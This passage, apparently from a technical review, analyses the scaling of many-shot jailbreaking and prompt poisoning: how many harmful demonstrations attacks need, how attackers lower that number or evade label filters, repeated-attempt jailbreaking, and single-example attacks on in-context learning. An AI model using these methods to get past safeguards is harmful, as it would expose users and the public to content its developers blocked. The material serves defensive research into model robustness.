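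### Why success can seem to come suddenly

For a one-word harmful answer, the probability of success is e^(−NLL). The table uses the invented values *C* = 10, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

The NLL halves in every row, so the log-log plot shows no sudden change. But a tester who sampled 50 answers at each length would probably see no harmful ones with 1 or 4 examples, about four with 16, and about 27 with 256. The attack would seem to start working at around 16 examples. Claude 2.0's success rates on harmful requests rose in a similar way.

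Average NLL can also make a model look much safer than it is when the attack almost never works on a few of the questions. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer to one question half the time and to another question once in a million tries. The average NLL is about 7.3, which would correspond to a success rate of 0.07% if both questions were alike, but the actual average success rate is 25%.

### How many examples an attacker needs

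Suppose an attack becomes useful once the NLL falls to some threshold *L*. If *K* is zero, the number of examples it needs is:

*n* = (*C*/*L*)^(1/*α*)

| Change | Calculation | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: *C*/*L* = 10, *α* = 0.5 | 10² | 100 |
| *C* doubled | 20² | 400 |
| *α* halved | 10⁴ | 10,000 |
| Both | 20⁴ | 160,000 |

Anil and colleagues fitted 205 examples into nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens each. At that length, a context window of 1 million tokens holds about 2,900 examples, and a window of 100,000 tokens holds about 290. Either is enough for the starting case. Doubling *C* raises the number of examples an attacker needs to 400, which would stop the attack in the smaller window but not in the larger one. Halving *α* raises it to 10,000, which would stop the attack in both, at least until context windows grow again.

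The attacker can also lower *C*, for instance by adding an agreeable opening to every answer. If this halved *C* in the starting case, the attacker would need 25 examples instead of 100.

With a positive floor, *L* − *K* replaces *L* in the formula. If *C* = 10, *L* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, as before, a floor of 0.5 raises the number of examples needed from 100 to 400, and a floor of 0.9 raises it to 10,000. If the floor is 1 or more, no number of examples is enough. For a one-word answer, the success rate can still approach 61% with a floor of 0.5, but it stays below 5% with a floor of 3.

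### Format, topic and model size

When Anil and colleagues changed the user and assistant labels in the insult test, the intercept changed but the slope stayed about the same. Filtering out the usual labels would therefore not protect a model for long, since an attacker could switch to other labels and the model would learn about as quickly. The four categories of harmful request also had similar exponents, despite their different content.

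A model's hidden states suggest why the labels matter so little. Anil and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and compared the hidden states at those words with a direction that separates the real labels. Within a few exchanges, the states for the new words lined up with the correct roles, even when the conversation started with the roles apparently reversed.

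Among versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of success. Anil and colleagues found this worrying because it suggests that larger models may be even more susceptible to the attack.

Their own appendix complicates the picture. On two harmless tests, TruthfulQA and the school mathematics set GSM8K, an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights followed a formula with separate terms for the number of examples *n* and the number of weights *N*:

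NLL = *C*₁ × (1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−*α*₁) + *C*₂ × (1 + *N*/*N*₀)^(−*α*₂)

Here a larger model has a lower floor but the same exponent for examples, *α*₁, as a small model. The formula did not work for questions about psychopathy. So whether larger models learn faster from examples or only start from a better position seems to depend on the task.

Newer results point both ways. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, attacked models that accept both images and text, using up to 12 harmful demonstrations. In the text version of the attack, the success rates were:

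| Demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0% | 29.6% | 21.5% | 20.8% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 46.2% | 43.5% | 40.6% | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 63.8% | 57.6% | 53.1% | 49.3% | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 71.6% | 63.1% | 61.7% | 60.3% | 46.9% | 50.5% |

Larger Qwen models were safer at every number of demonstrations tested. But 12 demonstrations multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 4 for the two smaller Qwen models and by nearly 6 for the two larger ones, which is compatible with what Anil and colleagues found. With enough further demonstrations, the larger models might no longer be safer, but the test stopped too early to tell.

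### Harmless tasks, and curves that flatten

Anil and colleagues also found power laws when they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 examples from six harmless datasets, including general-knowledge and logic questions. This suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning but doesn't prove it, because unrelated processes can produce curves of the same shape. If the mechanism is the same, a developer may struggle to block the attack without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

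Power laws also appear outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) fits one to the errors of video models. In one case, the error fell by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubled. At that rate, halving the error would take about 2,700 times as many examples.

Not every model keeps improving with more examples. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini gained only about 1.8% in accuracy between 8 and 512 harmless examples, and got worse between 64 and 512. GPT-5-mini gained 4.7%, while a model trained further to learn from long lists of examples gained more than 15%. In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) found that jailbreaks did not grow steadily stronger with more examples in models of around 8 billion weights. A power law fitted to short prompts can therefore overestimate the effect of long ones.

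### A toy model of the power law

Anil and colleagues also showed how a power law could arise from induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Their toy model works on prompts such as "banana→yellow, grass→green, sky→" in three stages:

1. Early layers gather the information from each example at its last token.
2. One attention head averages this information over all the examples.
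3. The remaining layers use the average to answer the final question.

Because the examples are a random sample, their average differs from its long-run value by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*n*. Differences in opposite directions mostly cancel out, and the remaining effect on the expected success rate shrinks as 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1. The head also attends to the start-of-prompt token, and the share of attention on that token also falls as 1/*n*, which gives the same exponent.

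The toy model does not explain why the exponent would differ between large and small models, and Anil and colleagues left it to others to test whether real models work this way. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that they don't. The toy model predicts a curve that levels off only when there are many examples, but curves that also level off when there are few tend to fit real models better. The differences in fit are small, so this is weak evidence against the toy model.

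### The Bayesian law

Arora and colleagues started from a different idea: a model has learned many tasks in training and uses the prompt to work out which one it is facing. Suppose that before it sees any examples, the model gives task *m* a prior probability of *ρ_m*. Suppose also that the attacker's kind of example has a probability of *p_m* under task *m*. If the examples are independent and all alike, the derivation takes three steps:

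1. Under task *m*, a run of *n* such examples has probability *p_m*^*n*.
2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of task *m* after the run is *ρ_m* × *p_m*^*n*, divided by the sum of the same product over all tasks.
3. The probability of one more such example is the average of *p_m* over the tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities.

Together these give:

P(next example) = Σ *ρ_m* *p_m*^(*n*+1) / Σ *ρ_m* *p_m*^*n*

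Real examples differ in length and in how much they reveal, so Arora and colleagues multiplied *n* by an efficiency coefficient, written *κ* below. They also grouped all the competing tasks together. With a plus sign for the attacker's task and a minus sign for the rest, the final formula is:

P(next example) = [*ρ*₊ *P*₊^(*κn*+1) + *ρ*₋ *P*₋^(*κn*+1)] / [*ρ*₊ *P*₊^(*κn*) + *ρ*₋ *P*₋^(*κn*)]

Under this formula, the odds of the attacker's task against the rest start at *ρ*₊/*ρ*₋, and each example multiplies them by (*P*₊/*P*₋)^*κ*. Ren and colleagues used the same reasoning for backdoors in a prompt.

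Suppose each example doubles the odds and the model starts at 1,000 to 1 against the harmful task. After 10 examples the odds are about even. Now suppose a developer cuts the starting odds 10,000-fold, to 10 million to 1 against. This seemingly enormous improvement adds very little safety, because the attacker needs only about 13 more examples, or 23 in total (2¹³ is 8,192 and 2¹⁴ is 16,384). The same 10,000-fold cut would also add about 13 examples if the model had started at a million to 1 against.

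### How well the Bayesian law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models that they trained on artificial data. The data came from five random processes, each with its own typical sequences, so the researchers knew what the tasks were and how common each was. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and used them to forecast the other 95%. Separately, they fitted the formulas to whole curves. They measured error as the root mean squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by the average true probability.

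| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when forecasting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Power law that also levels off at zero examples | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic curve | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian law | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

The Bayesian law gave the most accurate forecasts, but it had no advantage when the formulas were fitted to the whole curve. Its forecasting advantage also depended on grouping competing tasks. The original version, with a separate number for every pair of tasks, fitted whole curves slightly better, but its forecasting error was 0.1820, higher than that of any formula in the table. The extra numbers probably let it fit quirks in the first few points.

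No formula was clearly the best fit for real language models. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, on reasoning questions, personality questions and many-shot jailbreaks. The average fitting error was 0.1628 for the Bayesian law and 0.1675 for the power law, and most differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but they don't claim to have proved that it is Bayesian. The stronger argument for their law is that its parameters have a meaning, so a developer can use them to examine, for instance, whether training lowered only the starting odds of a harmful task or also weakened the model's knowledge of it.

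### Diminishing returns

The Bayesian law assumes that the hundredth example carries as much evidence as the first. Bigelow and colleagues dropped this assumption and combined the two approaches:

log odds of the target behaviour = *b* + *γ* × *n*^(1 − *d*)

Here *b* is the starting log odds, *γ* is the strength of the evidence and *d*, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which returns diminish. When *d* is zero, every example counts equally. The odds become even at:

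*n** = (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1 − *d*))

For yes/no personality questions, the crossover points predicted by this formula had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The law also fitted a sentiment task whose examples had consistently swapped labels. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies a law of the same form to a model learning the structure of a hidden network from its prompt, and proposes that more complex structures start with lower odds.

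Bigelow and colleagues also shifted the curve without adding examples. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's hidden states, and in their tests it changed *b* in proportion to its strength. Near the crossover point, a small amount of steering could change the model's behaviour abruptly. An attacker would need access to the model's internals to steer it this way.

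Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that evidence adds up at a constant rate, and their results help test that assumption. For GPT-5.4, the first four text demonstrations multiplied the odds of success by 3.4, the next four by 1.3 and the last four by 1.6. The first four raised the odds most, as diminishing returns would predict, but the last four raised them more than the middle four. A similar pattern could also arise if the model sometimes fails to produce a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse.

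Zhang and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended on how many of the demonstrations were harmful and how varied they were. With eight demonstrations, the attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 35.7% of the time when all eight were harmful, but only 12.2% when two were harmful and six were harmless. The success rate with no demonstrations was 10.8%, so the harmless ones nearly cancelled the effect of the harmful ones. When all eight were harmful, the attack succeeded 26.2% of the time if they came from a single category and 41.9% if they came from eight. Zhang and colleagues explain this difference by treating similar demonstrations as partly redundant evidence.

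### What the laws forecast

The table compares the laws for a one-word harmful answer that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The power law has *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0, and starts from a prompt with one example. In the simple Bayesian law, each example doubles the odds. The version with diminishing returns has the same starting odds and *γ*, but *d* = 0.5.

| Law | Examples for a 50% chance | Examples for a 99% chance | Examples for a 50% chance after the start is cut 10,000-fold |
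|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 100 | 470,000 | 540 |
| Bayesian law | 10 | 17 | 23 |
| Bayesian law with diminishing returns | 100 | 275 | 540 |

The power law and the Bayesian law with diminishing returns both give a 50% chance of success at 100 examples. At 25 examples, the power law gives 25% and the Bayesian law about 3%. To reach 99%, the power law needs about 1,700 times as many examples as the Bayesian law. This is because the chance of success rises quickly in the Bayesian laws once it passes 50%, while in the power law with no floor, each further gain requires multiplying the number of examples by a large factor.

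The last column matters more to a defender. Cutting the starting probability 10,000-fold forces the attacker to add 13 examples if evidence adds up evenly and about 440 if returns diminish. Either addition fits easily into a modern context window. Under both laws, lowering a model's initial probability of misbehaving delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, as long as the model keeps learning from the examples. The length of the delay depends on which law is right, and experiments on real models haven't yet settled that.

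### More attempts instead of more examples

An attacker can also resend a request with small random changes until one attempt works. Researchers have used a power law to describe how success grows with the number of attempts too, and it is easy to confuse with the power law for examples. More examples change the probability that a single response is harmful, whereas more attempts only give the attacker more chances at the same probability.

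If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1%, 44 attempts have a 4% chance of success. If harmful examples first raise *p* to 10%, the same 44 attempts have a 99% chance, so harmful examples and repeated attempts work well together.

For any one prompt, the chance of total failure, (1 − *p*)^*k*, falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Yet when researchers averaged success rates over many prompts, they found:

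−log(average success rate) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the mismatch. It examines repeated attempts to jailbreak versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 with 159 prompts. Each prompt followed the exponential curve, but some were far harder than others. As attempts accumulate, the easy prompts soon succeed, and the average success rate comes to depend on the few that almost never do. The paper proves that this produces a power law when the number of very hard prompts itself follows a power law near *p* = 0, where *p* is a prompt's chance of success on a single attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. The success rate against it rose faster than a power law because every prompt eventually worked, leaving no group of very hard prompts to slow the average.

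*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the average follows a power law. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 prompts, the exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli proposes that the difficulty of prompts follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves fewer extremely hard prompts than a power law requires. When fitted to at most 100 attempts, this model predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2, while a power law was off by factors of 1.4 to 20.

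Some researchers had also reported that the curve eventually turns exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test prompts, because once only the hardest prompt remains, the average follows that prompt's exponential curve. These experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion weights and an automated judge that often flagged harmless text. In a human check on one model, only 14% of the responses the judge had flagged were harmful. The exponent still drifted when Biroli used a stricter judge.

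## Is in-context learning gradient descent, and are prompt examples training data?

Scaling laws describe how strongly the examples in a prompt influence a model, but not how the model uses them. One popular explanation is that the model runs gradient descent, the method that sets a network's weights during training, on these examples. If so, a prompt full of harmful demonstrations would amount to brief fine-tuning on harmful data, and much of what researchers know about poisoned training data would apply to prompts. The mathematics is sound for very simple models, but the evidence for real language models is much weaker.

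### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent reduces a model's errors in small steps. A loss function measures how wrong the model's predictions are on its training examples. The gradient measures how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, and each step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, or learning rate, sets how far the weights move.

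The simplest case is a model that multiplies an input *x* by a single weight *w* to predict *y*. With *N* examples and a step size of *η*, the squared-error loss and the change in *w* from one step are:

loss = (1/2*N*) × Σ (*w* *x_i* − *y_i*)²

change in *w* = −(*η*/*N*) × Σ (*w* *x_i* − *y_i*) *x_i*

Suppose *w* starts at 0, the step size is 1, and there are four examples, all with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. Each error is −2, so the errors add up to −8 and *w* rises by 8/4 = 2. The new *w* fits the examples exactly, and the model predicts 6 for an input of 3.

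### How an attention layer can take the step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can produce the same 6 without changing any of its own weights. An attention layer compares the current token with the other tokens in the prompt, then adds up information from those tokens, weighted by how well each one matches. If *w* starts at 0, the prediction for a new input *x_q* after one step of gradient descent is:

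prediction = (*η*/*N*) × Σ *y_i* × (*x_i* × *x_q*)

This has the same form as attention. The product *x_i* × *x_q* measures the match between an example and the new input, and the label *y_i* is the information the layer adds up. In the case above, each example contributes ¼ × 2 × (1 × 3) = 1.5, and the four together make 6, without the layer ever storing the weight of 2.

Von Oswald and colleagues worked out layer weights that do this calculation for problems with many inputs and outputs. Their construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step in ordinary attention that turns the matches into positive shares adding up to 1.

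To test whether training arrives at these settings on its own, they trained a model with one linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples and its own hidden rule. The trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions. Models with several layers behaved like several steps of gradient descent, and some improved on the plain method by correcting for the curvature of the loss.

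Gradient descent occurs in both of the loops that Brown and colleagues described. In this experiment, the outer loop changes the layer's real weights over many training problems, while the inner loop adjusts a small implicit model, like *w* above, that exists only in the numbers passing through the layer. Von Oswald and colleagues use "training data" and "in-context data" interchangeably for the inner loop's examples. But they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, learn from context.

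### One altered example

Suppose an attacker changes one label from 2 to −14 in the case with four examples. The errors now add up to 8 instead of −8, so the weight becomes −2 and the prediction for an input of 3 becomes −6. The attacker can force any weight *t* by setting the altered label to 4*t* − 6. The attacker could also get a weight of −2 by leaving the label at 2 and changing that example's input from 1 to −7. With 100 examples, altering one label could still force a weight of −2, but that label would have to be −398.

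*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a model with one linear attention layer, trained on regression problems. An attacker can make the model give any chosen output for a particular query by replacing any one example in the prompt. The attacker can pick an ordinary-looking input and calculate the label, or pick any label except zero and calculate the input. This works at every stage of training, but the attacker has to know the model, the query and the rest of the prompt to do the calculation.

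The weakness comes from the algorithm, which cannot detect and ignore an outlier. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, has a similar flaw. A learner that took the median of the four labels would still output 2.

Anwar and colleagues also attacked models that had GPT-2's architecture, which uses ordinary attention, but were trained only on regression. In eight-layer models given 40 examples in the prompt, changing one example's input brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, but attacks that changed only labels usually had to change several. Longer prompts protected a model when a fixed number of examples was altered, but not when a fixed share was.

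Language models that classify text seem less fragile, since a single flipped label did only modest harm in Krishna Kumar's tests. One likely reason is that the attacker in the theorem can use a number as extreme as −398, while a label such as "negative" has no extreme version.

### The claim for language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the idea from small regression models to language models. They argued that demonstrations act as an implicit fine-tuning of the model itself. If the softmax is left out, the output of an attention head splits into a part that comes from the demonstrations and a part that comes from the rest of the prompt:

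attention output = (*W*₀ + Δ*W*) *q*

Here *q* represents the current token, *W*₀ gives the output without demonstrations, and Δ*W* is a sum of contributions from the demonstration tokens. Fine-tuning also adds a sum of contributions from examples to a weight matrix, so Dai and colleagues called the contributions in Δ*W* "meta-gradients". But many sums have this form, and the algebra doesn't show that these contributions reduce any particular loss. The case for treating in-context learning as gradient descent therefore depends on Dai and colleagues' experiments.

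They used two models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification datasets. For each dataset, they gave each model up to 32 demonstrations and separately fine-tuned a copy of it on the same examples, in the same order, one step per example. The fine-tuning changed only some of the attention weights. Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, the demonstrations also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.

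High accuracy explains part of this overlap. On SST-2, the smaller model's overlap was 91.8%, but with demonstrations it got 92.7% of all reviews right, so two unrelated methods would show about the same overlap. On SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, the overlap was 67% and the accuracy 45%. Accuracy alone can't explain the SST-5 overlap, although questions that one method can correct may be easier for any method.

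Dai and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare how the two methods changed the output of each attention layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The averages were 0.19 and 0.23, compared with roughly 0 for random changes.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that this measure can make unrelated changes look similar. Dai and colleagues rescaled every output to the same length before calculating the changes, which leaves a trace of the original output in both changes. Two random changes of a suitable size score 0.25, higher than either average for real models.

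Deutch and colleagues then removed this flaw and repeated the test on the smaller model. For comparison, they included a version with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. The table shows how similar the effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning were on five of the datasets.

| | SST-2 | SST-5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
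| Attention outputs, untrained model | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention patterns, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention patterns, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained model on four of the five datasets, so the similarity is not evidence that the model acquired a learning method through training. The results for attention patterns (how much weight the model puts on each token) are less clear. The trained model scored higher on three datasets, by a wide margin on SST-5.

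In-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in how information flows between layers. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's output depends only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on errors passed back from later layers. Deutch and colleagues tried a form of gradient descent in which each layer learns only from its own prediction. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns, but both scores were still low.

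They also pointed out that researchers use "gradient descent" for two things. Von Oswald and colleagues meant gradient descent on a small implicit model, while Dai and colleagues meant it on the language model's own weights. The results of Deutch and colleagues count against the claim about the model's own weights, but a language model could still contain small implicit models that learn by gradient descent.

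### What a transformer can do and what it does

A transformer could perform gradient descent with the right weights, but ordinary training may not produce those weights. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that earlier work had shown only that transformers can do this. The models in the earlier work trained on prompts made of input-output pairs from one family of problems, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text.

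Shen and colleagues also found the hand-built weights implausible. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also divides the step by *N*, the number of examples, but a trained model's weights stay fixed when that number changes from prompt to prompt. With no examples, the factor 1/*N* would be infinite.

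Another objection is that the order of the examples affects a language model's answers but not a step of gradient descent on a whole batch, because the step adds up the errors. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news demonstrations in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning in those orders. Deutch and colleagues replied that order does matter in gradient descent if the method takes examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. The reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because Shen and colleagues also tested two common variants of gradient descent, SGD and Adam, and LLaMA's in-context learning was more sensitive to order than either.

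Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight demonstrations they put in its prompts. The model's ten most likely next tokens differed more between fine-tuning and in-context learning than between two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. Eight examples were also far too few for fine-tuning, which reached 49% accuracy on SST-2 with eight and 75% with 512. But Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over their few examples, while Dai and colleagues used a single pass and the construction by von Oswald and colleagues takes about one step per layer, so some of the difference may come from overtraining.

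Even for regression, transformers may not be using gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-2-style models with a form of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and so needs far fewer steps. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three steps of Newton's method, and some individual layers matched hundreds of steps of gradient descent. The models also performed well when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, a condition that greatly slows gradient descent. But Fu and colleagues note that other researchers later found a variant of gradient descent that imitates Newton's method, so the disagreement depends partly on what counts as gradient descent.

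### Attacks that miss their target

If two systems learn in the same way, an attack designed for one should work on the other. The example with an altered input shows what happens if they don't. With three examples at *x* = 1 and one at *x* = −7, all with the label 2, one step of gradient descent gives a weight of −2, as the attacker intended. Least squares gives:

*w* = Σ *x_i* *y_i* / Σ *x_i*² = (6 − 14) / (3 + 49) ≈ −0.15

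The attacker has missed the target, but the answer is still badly wrong, because the correct weight is 2.

Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. Attacks calculated for one step of gradient descent made models with one linear attention layer produce almost exactly the output the attacker wanted. On GPT-2-style models, these attacks caused large errors but not the intended output. Attacks also transferred poorly between GPT-2-style models and least squares, especially attacks designed on the GPT-2-style models.

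Attacks transferred between small models that differed only in their random starting weights, but often failed to transfer between larger ones. Larger models may therefore arrive at different learning algorithms for the same task. Anwar and colleagues caution that the test doesn't show what those algorithms are, and that the models could be using one algorithm with different settings.

An attacker who just wants wrong answers therefore needs only a rough idea of how the victim model learns. This may help explain why ICLPoison's edits lowered GPT-4's accuracy even though the attacker designed them on Llama 2. An attacker who wants one particular answer needs to know much more about the model.

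### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a result that holds for ordinary attention, softmax included. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a small network that begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. Write *A*(*x*) for the attention output at token *x* without the context, and *A*(*C*, *x*) for the output with it. Dherin and colleagues looked for a change Δ*W* that would make up for removing the context:

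(*W* + Δ*W*) *A*(*x*) = *W* *A*(*C*, *x*)

The smallest change that works is:

Δ*W* = *W* [*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)] *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

This is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. It changes how *W* responds to the direction of *A*(*x*) but not to any perpendicular direction. A fuller version of the theorem covers stacks of layers with the shortcut connections that real transformers use. In a ten-layer model trained on regression, the outputs with the context and with the changed weights differed by about one millionth.

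Reading a prompt differs from retraining the model because Δ*W* depends on *x*, so each query needs a different weight change. Suppose *W* is the single number 3. For one question, the attention output is 2 without the context and 4 with it, so *W* would have to become 6 (6 × 2 = 3 × 4). For another question, the output is 1 without the context and 5 with it, so *W* would have to become 15 (15 × 1 = 3 × 5), and no single value works for both. Dherin and colleagues say that, for transformers in general, one fixed change of weights cannot exactly represent a context. The change also has to be recalculated for every new token the model writes.

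A fixed change to the weights may still approximate the prompt's effect. Dherin and colleagues fitted such a change using up to 100 sample queries, and its results on new queries approached those of the full prompt as they used more samples. They tested this only for a one-layer model on regression problems.

The theorem is also too general to show that a model is learning, because it applies to any prompt, including one with no examples, and to any weights, including random ones. Dherin and colleagues write the changes caused by successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way with a suitable loss. Their better evidence is a direct comparison in which the implicit changes and the changes from real fine-tuning on the same examples lowered the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions, though all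 of their experiments used regression. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) still describes both the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts as accounts of stylised models.

### Misleading a model with true statements

Researchers can still use the gradient-descent account to make predictions about attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, used it to study prompts in which every statement is true. GPT-2 normally names tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport. After two copies of the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball", the smallest version answered "basketball". The medium version gave that answer after eight copies and the large one after eleven.

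In their theory, a model with *L* linear attention layers takes *L* steps of gradient descent, starting from what it remembers from training. The attacker repeats one example that is very similar to the query but lies just across the boundary between the two classes, so that its correct label is the opposite of the query's. The step size is fixed in training at roughly 1/(*nL*), where *n* is the number of examples in each training prompt. For *N* copies of the attacker's example, each with *d* input numbers, the theory gives an upper limit on the error rate:

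error ≤ *c*₁ − *c*₂ × (1 − *k* × *Nd*/(*nL*))^*L*

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants, and *k* stands for constants and slowly changing factors that the theory doesn't specify. The limit rises as the attacker adds copies, and falls with longer training prompts or more layers. If *k* stays the same, further layers soon add little benefit. When *k* × *Nd*/*n* is 0.5, the term in brackets, raised to the power *L*, is 0.50 for one layer and 0.60 for eight, and it stays below 0.61 for any number of layers.

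Experiments on small linear models agreed with the theory. The GPT-2 result is weaker support, because each copy of the sentence also repeats the word "basketball", which the model may be copying, and because the larger versions of GPT-2 have more weights as well as more layers. Anwar and colleagues, whose attacker could alter examples in any way, found no consistent benefit from extra layers.

### Many-shot jailbreaking as harmful fine-tuning

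*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, applies the gradient-descent account to many-shot jailbreaking. It interprets the attack as "implicit malicious fine-tuning", in which each harmful demonstration acts like a training step.

Chen and colleagues found the two directions in which a model's hidden states varied most across harmful and harmless prompts, which roughly separated the two kinds. They then placed harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and tracked the request's hidden state along these directions. In both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the request was in the harmful region after one demonstration, moved closer to the harmless side with two, four and eight, and was on the harmless side after 16.

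This shows that the models represent the same request differently as harmful examples accumulate. The Bayesian account also predicts a gradual shift, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent is responsible. A model may still refuse a request whose representation has reached the harmless side. Chen and colleagues report that attacks on Qwen succeeded 22.0% of the time with 32 demonstrations and 39.5% with 256. (Inconsistently, their main results give 39.5% for 32 demonstrations.) The success rate on Llama peaked at 64 demonstrations.

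A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes that demonstrations have the effect of a gradient step. Chen and colleagues define the hidden state after the demonstrations as the state the model would have after a gradient step on them, then calculate how such a step would move the hidden state. They also rely on the formula of Dherin and colleagues, which guarantees some change of weights but not one that makes harmful answers more likely.

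The derivation also doesn't explain why more demonstrations make the attack stronger. Chen and colleagues add up the gradients of all *N* examples for real fine-tuning, but divide the sum by *N* for the shift in the hidden state. To show the difference, the table gives the weight in the one-weight model after a single pass through identical examples (*x* = 1, *y* = 2), starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1.

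| Examples | One step on the average | One step on the sum | One small step per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.63 |
| 64 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 2.00 |

Averaging the gradients gives 64 examples no more effect than one. Real demonstrations differ, so averaging more of them would make the direction of the shift more consistent, but wouldn't make a typical shift larger. Adding up the gradients makes the effect grow, but it soon overshoots the correct weight of 2 and breaks the derivation's assumption that the total step is small. Taking one step per example produces growth that levels off, which looks more like a real attack, but Chen and colleagues don't use that formula for the hidden state.

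Shen and colleagues object that a model with fixed weights has no obvious way to adjust its step size by dividing by *N*, the number of examples. It might add up the examples' effects instead. Li and colleagues assume that it does, which is why their theory predicts growth. Ordinary attention falls between adding and dividing, because the softmax makes the demonstrations share a fixed total of attention with the rest of the prompt. Their combined share can grow as demonstrations accumulate, but it can't exceed that total. A version of the fine-tuning account could therefore explain the growth, but it would have to specify how the model combines the examples.

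### Are demonstrations training data?

The comparison with training is also an argument about what to call the examples in a prompt. Its simplest form is:

1. Training data are examples from which a system works out a rule that it then applies to new inputs.
2. A language model works out such a rule from the demonstrations in its prompt.
3. Demonstrations are therefore training data.

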